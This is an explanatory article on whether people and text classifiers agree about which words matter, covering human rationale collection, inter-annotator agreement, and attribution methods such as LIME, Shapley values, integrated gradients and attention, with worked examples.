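# Do people and text classifiers agree on which words matter?

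## What does it mean for people and a text classifier to agree on which words matter?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort product reviews into positive and negative, flag hate speech and file articles by topic. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples instead of following written rules, so even their builders often cannot say why a text got a particular label. Researchers have therefore developed ways to score how much each word contributed to the label, and they often compare those scores with the words that people pick out as important.

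A classifier might label the sentence "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful" positive with probability 0.80 and negative with probability 0.20. The classifier processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each of the nine words can count as one token. A feature importance score measures how much one word contributed to the classifier's output. The nine scores together make up a saliency map, which software usually displays by colouring the important words more strongly. An attribution method is the procedure that computes this map from the model. A reader who also finds the review positive and marks "waiter" and "wonderful" as the reason has produced a human rationale.

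If the saliency map gives its two highest scores to "waiter" and "wonderful", the reader and the classifier agree completely. If the top scores go to "wonderful" and "but" instead, they agree on one word out of two. Neither may be wrong, because the reader's marks and the saliency map may measure different things.

### Three questions that look like one

Studies of agreement often blur the following:

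- Which words justify the label? The reader's answer is "waiter" and "wonderful".
- Which words does a person think the model used? The same reader might guess "wonderful" and "cold", on the theory that a machine looks for strong adjectives and has no use for waiters.
- Which words did the model use? In the supposed case, "wonderful" and "but".

People who mark rationales are justifying a label. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, classes such marks as evidence and adds that evidence alone does not explain anything. For example, marking "waiter" and "wonderful" does not show how those words outweigh the cold food. Asking why a text has its label is too open-ended, so researchers ask more specific questions, which vary between studies. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked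 for the most important words that would persuade someone to see or avoid a film. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, asked for the words that indicate the sentiment the annotator had chosen. Tan also cites a long line of psychological work showing that people report their own mental processes badly, so a rationale may justify the label well without accurately recording what swayed the reader.

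Guessing which words the model used is a different task, and people do it with their own reading of the text in mind. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences, each with a coloured saliency map, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was to the model. The colours showed the importance scores directly, but the scores were random and so unrelated to the words' meanings. People still rated short words lower and words with strong sentiment higher. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people fill in the model's reasoning by analogy with their own. If so, a guess about which words mattered to the model is partly a justification based on the person's own reading, even when they can see the map.

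What the model used is the hardest of these to establish. We can inspect every number inside a neural network, but none is labelled as the importance of a word such as "but". An attribution method has to define importance before computing it, for example by deciding what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Human-model agreement therefore compares what people marked or guessed with an estimate of what the model used. The sentiment and personal-attack datasets that Tan reviews contain marks, not guesses.

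People and a classifier can disagree about which words matter even when neither has made a mistake. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews for each. These classifiers add up a fixed weight for each word, so there is little doubt about which words they use. They also performed well, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of at least 0.90. Yet "problems" counted towards a positive label, and in reviews of car products "fit" counted towards a negative one. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they mostly mention fit when it doesn't. Few readers would mark "fit" as a reason for a bad review, but the word does help predict one.

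*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This correlation is an accident of the collection and would not hold elsewhere.

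A person's marks would disagree with both classifiers, and the disagreement alone would look the same in both cases. The classifier might also behave sensibly while the saliency map misdescribes it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, argue against using human marks as an answer key because a mismatch can come from a poor attribution method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. In the restaurant example, any of these could explain a high score on "but".

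### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people find reasonable. Studies usually measure it as agreement with human rationales, so a saliency map that highlights "waiter" and "wonderful" is highly plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. A map that highlights "but" is faithful if the model relied on "but", even if that looks odd to a reader.

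An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a system in which a separate component, trained on justifications that people wrote, generates a justification for each of the model's decisions. These justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning. In this case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

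Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend that human judgement play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with human rationales, likewise treats agreement with those rationales as a measure of plausibility that does not establish what the model relied on. Researchers instead test faithfulness indirectly, usually by deleting or altering words and checking how the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts validating faithfulness as an open problem.

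### Why people measure agreement

One use is to choose among attribution methods. Dozens exist, and they conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Words marked by people are an obvious standard for choosing between methods, subject to the objection about mismatches. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead had people use the explanations. Participants saw highlighted words and picked the more reasonable of two classifiers, guessed the label from the highlighted words alone, or settled cases in which the classifier had low confidence. The nine methods they compared had different strengths across these tasks, so the best method depends partly on what the explanation is for.

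Checking agreement can also expose a classifier that gets its labels right for the wrong reasons, as with "Posting". Accuracy on held-out texts will not reveal this if those texts come from the same flawed collection. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, describe human rationales as a tool for this kind of check, and give the example of a classifier that should recognise arguments but relies on words tied to particular topics. Someone still has to look at each word the check flags, since it only finds words that may be a problem and would flag "Fit" as well as "Posting".

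Agreement also matters when deciding what to show users. Lai, Cai and Tan observe in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that a person who makes decisions with a model's help may see only the highlighted words, whereas a developer usually knows how the model works. Puzzling highlights can make such a person lose trust, and Qu and colleagues warn that people will also invent wrong reasons for them. One response is to hide the puzzling words, but this is less honest. Qu and colleagues tried explaining them instead. In their study of 300 people, participants did best when they could see how often a word occurred in positive and in negative reviews, together with examples or typical phrases. With the frequencies alone, people could name the right sentiment but did not find the display understandable, helpful or trustworthy.

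The remaining use is testing how fragile a classifier is. Suppose changing "wonderful" to "lovely" in the restaurant review flips the label to negative. The edited text is an adversarial example, a slightly changed text that the classifier gets wrong even though a person would read it much the same way. To find such edits, a tester needs to know which words the classifier relies on. If people could name those words, their judgement might replace scores computed from the model. But they would have to guess which words the model used, and a good justification of the label may not help them do that.

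### From training data to a measure of explanations

Zaidan and colleagues collected rationales in 2007 to make classifiers more accurate, not to explain them. One of them went through 1,800 film reviews and highlighted the phrases that supported each label, on average between eight and nine per review. For every phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The unmarked text was also useful, since a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything except them.

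Interest in explanation grew with neural networks, and much of it focused on a component called attention. In the networks of that period, attention gave each token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the network used these weights to combine its representations of the tokens before choosing a label. The weights seemed to provide a saliency map without extra computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on recurrent networks, which process a text one token after another. They compared the attention weights with gradient-based scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 on long film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. In much simpler networks, which encode each word without its neighbours,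 it was around 0.65 on both. They also searched for other attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative review, the network's own weights favoured "waste", but a substitute set that favoured "was" produced the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test was too easy to fail. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights one text at a time, inside a network whose other parts had been trained with the old ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire networks to match the original predictions while spreading attention differently. They succeeded, though the differences were less extreme. They then used the weights in a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours, and found that the original weights had captured something about the words that the substitutes had not. On film reviews, this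 model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the substitutes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), by Serrano and Smith, found that attention weights are only noisy predictors of importance, even for the parts of the network that attention acts on directly. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention to explain predictions when saliency methods exist. It also noted that the dispute mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, unlike the transformers that were replacing them.

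Sen and colleagues thought the dispute had left people out. They gathered 15,000 sets of marked words, three for each of 5,000 Yelp reviews, and asked directly whether people and networks focus on the same words. This made agreement a subject of study in its own right. The older lines of work have continued and are sometimes combined in a single system. For example, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention on words that at least half of the annotators marked, then presents the most heavily weighted tokens as the classifier's own rationale.

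Large language models have since added a new kind of explanation to compare, the self-explanation, in which a model classifies a text and then names the words that led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares self-explanations from four models with human rationales for film reviews, news articles about forced labour and claims about the climate. It finds that agreement depends heavily on text length and task difficulty. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns to question answering and examines whether models' own rationales and attribution scores put into words are equally useful for predicting what the model will do.

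## How are people's judgements collected, and how far do people agree with each other?

A human rationale depends partly on how the researcher asked for it. Most studies use binary highlighting, in which the annotator marks a word or leaves it unmarked. This is quick, and the marks are easy to compare with a classifier's highest-scoring words. However, it doesn't rank the marked words, so if someone marks "waiter" and "wonderful" in the restaurant review, we can't tell whether they think "wonderful" matters far more.

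Graded highlighting lets the annotator separate strong evidence from weak, for example by scoring each marked word from 1 to 3. The scores rank the words by importance, but scoring takes longer, and one person's 2 may be another person's 3. Researchers can also get grades by averaging several people's binary marks, as Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) did in *HateXplain*, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. A word that two of three people marked then scores 0.67. This grade shows the share of people who chose the word, not how strongly they felt about it.

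A researcher can instead ask about single words. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowdworkers enter a 1 or a 0 beside every word of a text, and Schuff and colleagues' participants rated individual words from 1 to 7. People are less likely to overlook a word when they have to judge every one. But scoring each word separately is a little artificial, because words affect each other's meaning. In "not good", for example, neither word is negative in the way the phrase is.

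### Watching people read

Eye-tracking records which words people look at and for how long, so every word gets a continuous score without anyone being asked which words matter. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) compares such recordings with a classifier's attention weights on two sets of sentiment texts. Twelve people read the first set, 400 sentences from film reviews, and seven read the second, 392 sentences from film reviews and Twitter. The four words that readers looked at most included about 50% of the classifier's four highest-weighted words in the first set and about 40% in the second. Random weights matched the readers less well, but the correlation over whole sentences was not strong. Adjectives tended to get more of both the readers' attention and the classifier's weight.

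It is hard to say how much of this overlap reflects importance. The seven readers had to label each sentence, but the twelve mostly just read, and rated the film in only 47 cases. People also look longer at longer words, as *WebQAmGaze* (2023), a collection of webcam eye-tracking data, confirms. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "mesmerizing" received 32% of the eye's pauses, "achieves" 24%, "often" 17% and "poetry" 15%. "Mesmerizing" is clearly the word that makes the review positive, but it is also the longest, and the other three words are nearly in order of length too.

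Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, tested whether gaze could replace the words people mark as rationales. Their task was question answering, so the rationale was the correct answer within a paragraph. They measured how well reading times separated the answer from the other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages for English, Spanish and German were between 0.59 and 0.73. An attribution method that traces the output back through the model's layers scored between 0.67 and 0.96 on questions the models could answer. People who spent longer on a text were also more likely to answer wrongly. Attribution methods ranked in a similar order whether they were compared with gaze or with human rationales, so gaze may be good enough for comparing methods even though it is a poor substitute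 for the marks themselves.

### What annotators are told to do

Even with plain highlighting, the result depends on several choices, including whether annotators choose the label or are given it. Giving everyone the same label keeps them on the same question, but anyone who disagrees with it has to defend another person's answer. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let people choose, because explaining other people's choices is error-prone and a fixed label may suit some groups' intuitions better than others'. This left them with less data to analyse, since to compare rationales fairly they kept only the sentences on which all their groups had chosen the same label. In one set of film reviews, that was 152 of 263.

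*HateXplain* mixes the two approaches. Three crowdworkers voted on whether a post was hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three people then marked the words that justified the majority label. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original voters back, so some people may have justified a label they would not have chosen. Nobody marked words in the normal posts. Likewise, *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) describes a Brazilian Portuguese collection with rationales for its 3,500 offensive comments but none for the other 3,500. Neither collection therefore records which words people think make a post harmless.

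The order of reading and marking seems to matter less. In a pilot with eight people, Sen and colleagues compared marking words after reading the whole review with marking them along the way. Agreement was 73% when people read first and 69% when they marked along the way, and reading first also produced fewer marks that contradicted the chosen sentiment. The participants split evenly on which they preferred. A difference of four percentage points is weak evidence with only eight people, but Sen and colleagues used the read-first design for their main collection.

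The words people mark depend heavily on how much of the evidence they are asked for. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", someone marking all the evidence marks both words, while someone marking only enough of it can stop at one. Chiang and Lee varied the instructions for 100 film-review sentences whose labels were obvious. People marked 21% of the words on average when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples with whole phrases marked. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between annotators, whereas showing examples did not improve agreement. But an annotator who followed the removal instruction literally could leave both "superb" and "wonderful" unmarked, because removing either word may not lower anyone's confidence while the other is still there.

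Which attribution method looks best can depend on these instructions. Chiang and Lee used the same classifier and the same saliency maps from five methods, and scored the maps against each set of marks. Integrated gradients came first under the removal instruction, with an agreement score of 0.47. Under the whole-phrase examples, it scored 0.34, behind two related methods that scored 0.41.

Annotators vary a great deal in how reliable they are. Crowdwork platforms record how often employers have accepted a worker's past tasks. When Chiang and Lee used workers with an acceptance rate above 80%, about 17% of the annotations for one set of questions had no marked words, although they had told workers they would reject these. Among workers with a rate above 95%, this fell to 1.7%, but some still marked only the first word or picked words at random. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers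 by hand.

Experts could mark the words instead of crowdworkers, but it is hard to find a comparison that isolates the effect of expertise. Brandl and Eberle used two sets of marks on sentences from the same film-review collection. One set came from about eight crowdworkers per sentence, who chose the labels themselves, and the other from two native speakers with linguistic training, who were given the labels. Any difference between the sets could come from the expertise or from the way the labels were assigned. Many older datasets have too little documentation for even this much checking. Chiang and Lee found none among the seven collections in *ERASER* that documented both the annotators' qualifications and their detailed instructions.

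### Merging several people's marks

Researchers usually collect marks from several people and merge them into one target. Suppose three people read "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful" and all find it positive. One marks only "wonderful". Another marks "waiter" and "wonderful". The third marks everything from "but" to the end. Sen and colleagues found similar differences among real annotators, some of whom picked out keywords while others selected entire sentences. The classifier's two highest-scoring words are "wonderful" and "but", as before.

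| Merging rule | Target | Part of the target the classifier found |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: everyone marked it | "wonderful" | 1 of 1 |
| Majority: at least two marked it | "waiter", "wonderful" | 1 of 2 |
| Union: anyone marked it | "but", "the", "waiter", "was", "wonderful" | 2 of 5 |
| Average: the share who marked it | "wonderful" 1; "waiter" 0.67; "but", "the" and "was" 0.33 each | 1.33 of 2.67 |

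For the same human and classifier choices, the classifier finds every target word when the target is the intersection of people's choices, but less than half of them when it is the union. However, its choice of "but" counts as a mistake under the intersection and as correct under the union.

Real data show the same spread. In Sen and colleagues' 50-word reviews, each person marked 10 to 12 words on average, but all three people marked only 5 (the intersection), and at least one person marked 22 (the union). Researchers also merge the same marks differently. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the union of the *HateXplain* annotators' marks, while *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps words that at least half of them marked. When a *HateXplain* post has only two sets of marks, as some do, a threshold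 of "at least half" gives the union, while "more than half" gives the intersection.

### How far people agree

Agreement among people is often called the human ceiling, because a classifier can't reasonably be expected to match people better than they match each other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this agreement for the two hate speech collections. Brandl and Eberle report it for Climate-Fever, which pairs claims about the climate with evidence from Wikipedia, and for RaFoLa, a corpus of news articles about forced labour.

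| Collection | Who marked the words | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain* | two or three crowdworkers per post | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 |
| *HateBRXplain* | two experts | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 |
| Climate-Fever | three personally recruited annotators | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 |
| RaFoLa | two annotators, on 100 shared articles | intersection-over-union | 0.73 |

The agreement figures for forced labour and the climate are different statistics, so they don't show that people agree twice as well about forced labour. Alpha and kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance. Intersection-over-union is the number of words both people marked divided by the number that either marked, with no correction for chance. If two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word text and share 15, their intersection-over-union is 0.60 and their kappa is 0.69. If they each mark 60 and share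 45, their intersection-over-union is still 0.60, but their kappa falls to 0.38 because two people who mark that many words will often overlap by chance.

The two alphas are on the same scale, but the gap of 0.13 does not measure what expertise adds, because the collections differ in language, annotators and content. Climate-Fever annotators also had a harder task than highlighting, because they had to decide whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given, and some of the retrieved evidence mentioned bears but not which kind. Sen and colleagues also found less agreement on longer reviews. On a scale where 0.5 means no similarity, agreement between pairs of people fell from 0.73–0.75 on 50-word reviews to 0.69–0.71 on 200-word ones.

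Agreement between individual people does not strictly limit how well a classifier can match their combined marks. On the 50-word reviews, one of Sen and colleagues' networks scored 0.79 against the words that all three people marked, higher than any pair of people scored against each other. This shared set leaves out most of the words on which people differ, so it is easier to match than any one person's marks. A fair comparison would score another person, whose marks were not used to make the set, against the same set.

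### "Human" rationales that a language model wrote

Some recent agreement figures do not measure independent human judgement. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on film-review sentences from the SST-2 collection and ungrammatical sentences from the CoLA collection. Its main text describes the test rationales as human annotations, but according to the appendix, a language model generated rationales and two people verified a subset. The reported alphas are 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives the same figures and description of the checking.

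Two people who check the same suggested highlights will tend to agree because they started from the same suggestions. An alpha of 0.84 may therefore reflect how acceptable the suggestions looked more than which words the two would have picked unaided. A more independent check compared the SST-2 prompt's output with a small set of examples that people had marked themselves, and about 42% of the words the model marked were not in the human rationales. In Mihaila and colleagues' comparison, the new attribution method relies on a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the rationales, so some of its apparent agreement with people could be agreement between two related models.

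Both papers also list an alpha of 0.46 for the *HateXplain* rationales. Mathew and colleagues report this number where they describe the labels, and compare it with figures from other hate speech datasets, at least one of which has no rationales. The number appears to measure agreement on the labels, so Muscato and colleagues' 0.49 is the better figure.

### Whose judgement?

An overall agreement figure can hide consistent differences between groups. Jakobsen and colleagues analysed which words 744 people marked in two sets of sentiment sentences and one set of common-sense questions. They divided the annotators into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Even where all six groups chose the same label, they marked different words. White annotators' word choices were on average closer to everyone else's, while those of young Black annotators were further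 away, especially on the sentiment sentences.

Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups' rationales with those of 16 classifiers. On sentiment, the classifiers usually matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except that on SST-2 they matched young White annotators better than older ones. The average agreement was an F1 score of 0.29. The average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a fifth of the average agreement. Larger classifiers did not have smaller gaps. A classifier that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match its rationales, so checking accuracy alone would miss the difference.

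The groups are less precise than their names suggest. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers replaced them. Each sentence had only one annotator from each group, so the results can show tendencies across many sentences but not how a whole group would mark any one sentence.

### Noise or information?

One response to disagreement is to treat it as noise and average it away. This makes sense for the careless crowdworkers, such as anyone who marked the first word of every text. The labels contain mistakes too. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier had contradicted the *HateXplain* label, and found problems with 335. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The researchers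 reviewed only disputed posts, so the error rate in the whole collection is probably much lower. But a post wrongly labelled normal has no rationale, and adding annotators at the highlighting stage would not supply one.

Muscato and colleagues, by contrast, argue that people can reasonably disagree about which words make a post hateful, and that a majority vote erases this disagreement. They therefore keep the share of annotators who marked each word, and also train classifiers on these shares. Sen and colleagues found similar disagreement in restaurant reviews, where some people read "I come here often" as praise and others as neutral, and both readings are reasonable.

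The group differences are strong evidence that some disagreement is informative, because random carelessness would not produce similar patterns across datasets. A majority vote removes any word that only a minority notices, even if they notice it reliably. Averaging keeps the word at a low weight, but a weight of 0.33 could come from a worker who clicked at random or from the only annotator who recognised a slur. To tell these cases apart, researchers need each person's marks, and preferably some information about the annotators. Jakobsen and colleagues released both, including the annotations they had excluded from their analysis.

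## How is a word's importance to the model computed, and is there one answer?

Some attribution methods compute a word's importance by removing words and recording how the output changes, while others use the network's internal calculations. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to a positive label for the text $x$.

### Removing words

Occlusion is the simplest method. Run the classifier on the full text, remove one word, run it again and subtract:

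$$\text{score of word } i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

The classifier gave the restaurant review "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Suppose that removing words changes that probability as follows.

| Word removed | Probability without it | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.35 | +0.45 |
| "but" | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| "waiter" | 0.74 | +0.06 |
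| any one of "the", "food" and "was" | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0 to +0.02 |
| "cold" | 0.92 | −0.12 |

As before, "wonderful" and "but" have the two highest scores. However, many studies ignore the sign and rank words by the size of the score, which puts "cold" ahead of "but". This also drops "waiter" from the classifier's top three words, leaving "wonderful" as the only one of the reader's two choices among them.

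The scale of the output matters too. "Cold" has about a quarter of the effect of "wonderful" when measured in probabilities, but about half when measured in log-odds, a scale that classifiers often use internally before converting to probabilities. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that includes both choices, since they are rarely obvious from a published saliency map.

Occlusion measures what a word adds to an otherwise complete text. This can be misleading when one word changes the effect of another. For example, a model might give the review "not good" a 0.10 probability of being positive, compared with 0.45 for "not" alone, 0.90 for "good" alone and 0.50 for no words. Occlusion then gives "good" a score of 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35, so it looks like a reason for a negative label, even though "good" alone raises the probability of a positive label from 0.50 to 0.90.

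Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order in which the words could arrive. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. If "good" arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of +0.40. If it arrives after "not", it lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.10, a change of −0.35. The average is +0.025. For a text with $d$ words, the general formula is

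$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any group of words that leaves out word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$ in a random order. A Shapley value therefore measures the average effect of adding a word to these partial texts. An exact calculation takes four runs of the classifier for two words, 512 for nine and over a billion for thirty, so in practice people use approximations, many of which are called SHAP.

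LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and looks for word scores that add up to roughly the right output every time. It does this by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big[f(x_z) - \Big(\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)\Big]^2$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of scored words small. In a given copy $x_z$, $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is still there and 0 if it is gone. The constant $\phi_0$ is the fitted output with no words, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A LIME score thus estimates a word's effect in texts similar to this one. Because the deletions are random, the scores can also change when someone runs LIME again on the same classifier, an instability that Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*,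 mention as well documented.

In "not good", the weights LIME gives each version of the text can change the sign of the score for "good". If LIME uses all four versions with equal weights and no penalty, "good" gets +0.025, the same as its Shapley value. If the original instead has a weight of 1, the one-word versions 0.5 and the empty text 0.25, "good" gets −0.10.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
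|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.80 | −0.35 | −1.15 |
| LIME, closer copies weighted more | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.425 | +0.025 | −0.40 |
| Shapley value | −0.425 | +0.025 | −0.40 |

All of these methods rank "not" as more important than "good", but they differ on whether "good" counts for or against a positive label, even though each is calculated correctly. The Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the actual change in the output, from 0.50 with no words to 0.10 with both, whereas the occlusion scores add up to nearly three times that change.

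Every removal method must also specify what, if anything, replaces the missing word. Deleting "wonderful" leaves "The food was cold but the waiter was", which is unlike most reviews in the training data, so the classifier's output may change partly because the sentence is incomplete. A tester could substitute another word, but then the score depends on the substitute. "Wonderful" would probably look more important when replaced with "rude" than with "friendly".

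### Using gradients

A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each of these numbers changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding $e_i$ by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

Gradient times input measures how fast the output would change if we scaled the word's embedding up or down a little. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the words. But it can give a low score to a word that has already had its full effect. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, so gradient times input there is only 0.034. Similarly, "wonderful" could get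 a score near zero if the classifier already gives the review a probability near 1 of being positive, even if "wonderful" is what raised the probability that high.

Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, such as a text made of meaningless padding tokens, and moving to the real text in small steps. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the total change in the embedding:

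$$(e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is $e'$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. For the curve above, the result is 0.993, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, so each score measures how much its word contributed to that difference.

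A different baseline can therefore change the scores completely. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both to 0, each input gets 0.5. If it sets only the second to 0, the second input gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both answers are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline. Text adds a further difficulty because the points between a padding token and "wonderful" do not correspond to any word, and the classifier's training did not cover them.

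### Looking inside the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it up backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. Each unit in the network passes its share, called relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ passes back. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. LRP therefore measures each word's share of the output under a particular rule for dividing it. Some other versions of the rule add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the result from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Others favour positive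 contributions. Under some rules, a word that has no effect on the output can receive relevance.

Attention weights also come from inside the network. In a simple network with one attention mechanism, the weight of token $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is a score that the network has learned to compute for that token. The weight sets the token's share of the combined representation, but doesn't measure how that representation affects the label. It also has no sign, so a high weight on "cold" would not tell us whether "cold" counted for or against a positive label.

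Transformers have many attention mechanisms in each of many layers, so using attention to measure a word's importance requires choosing how to combine them. Attention rollout, a common method, averages each layer's table of weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself, then multiplies the resulting tables together. Rollout often favours punctuation and special tokens, and attributions for large language models can similarly fall on formatting tokens. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found that rollout favoured such tokens on a sentiment classifier, while integrated gradients picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients are more faithful, but the comparison is small, and Kancharla judges faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words look like likely influences, which is closer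 to measuring plausibility.

### How much do the methods disagree on real classifiers?

In 2019, Lai and colleagues compared lists of important words using Yelp reviews, sentences from film reviews, and a mix of real and fake hotel reviews. For Yelp, they took the ten most important words according to each classifier's built-in measure, such as its word weights or attention. The lists from a linear classifier and from BERT, an early transformer, had an average intersection-over-union of 0.18, or about three shared words out of ten. For lists from two versions of the linear classifier, the average was 0.76.

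Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the classifiers, but different methods also picked out different words for the same classifier. For one restaurant review, the ten words with the highest attention weights in BERT and the ten that LIME scored highest for BERT had only "enough" in common. For the linear classifier, the built-in list and LIME's list shared five words. Lai and colleagues had expected the methods to agree at least on the most important word, but agreement on that word was generally not much better than on longer lists.

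*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five attribution methods on five datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two methods rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.20 means the methods agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%. The average tau between attention and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and from 0.01 to 0.32 on a recurrent network.

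The other methods hardly agreed with each other on DistilBERT either, so this may not count against attention in particular. Average tau was between 0.00 and 0.29 for every pair except two in which one method is built on the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, had a tau of only 0.04 for DistilBERT on film-review sentences, compared with 0.81 for the recurrent network. Results from older networks therefore may not carry over to transformers.

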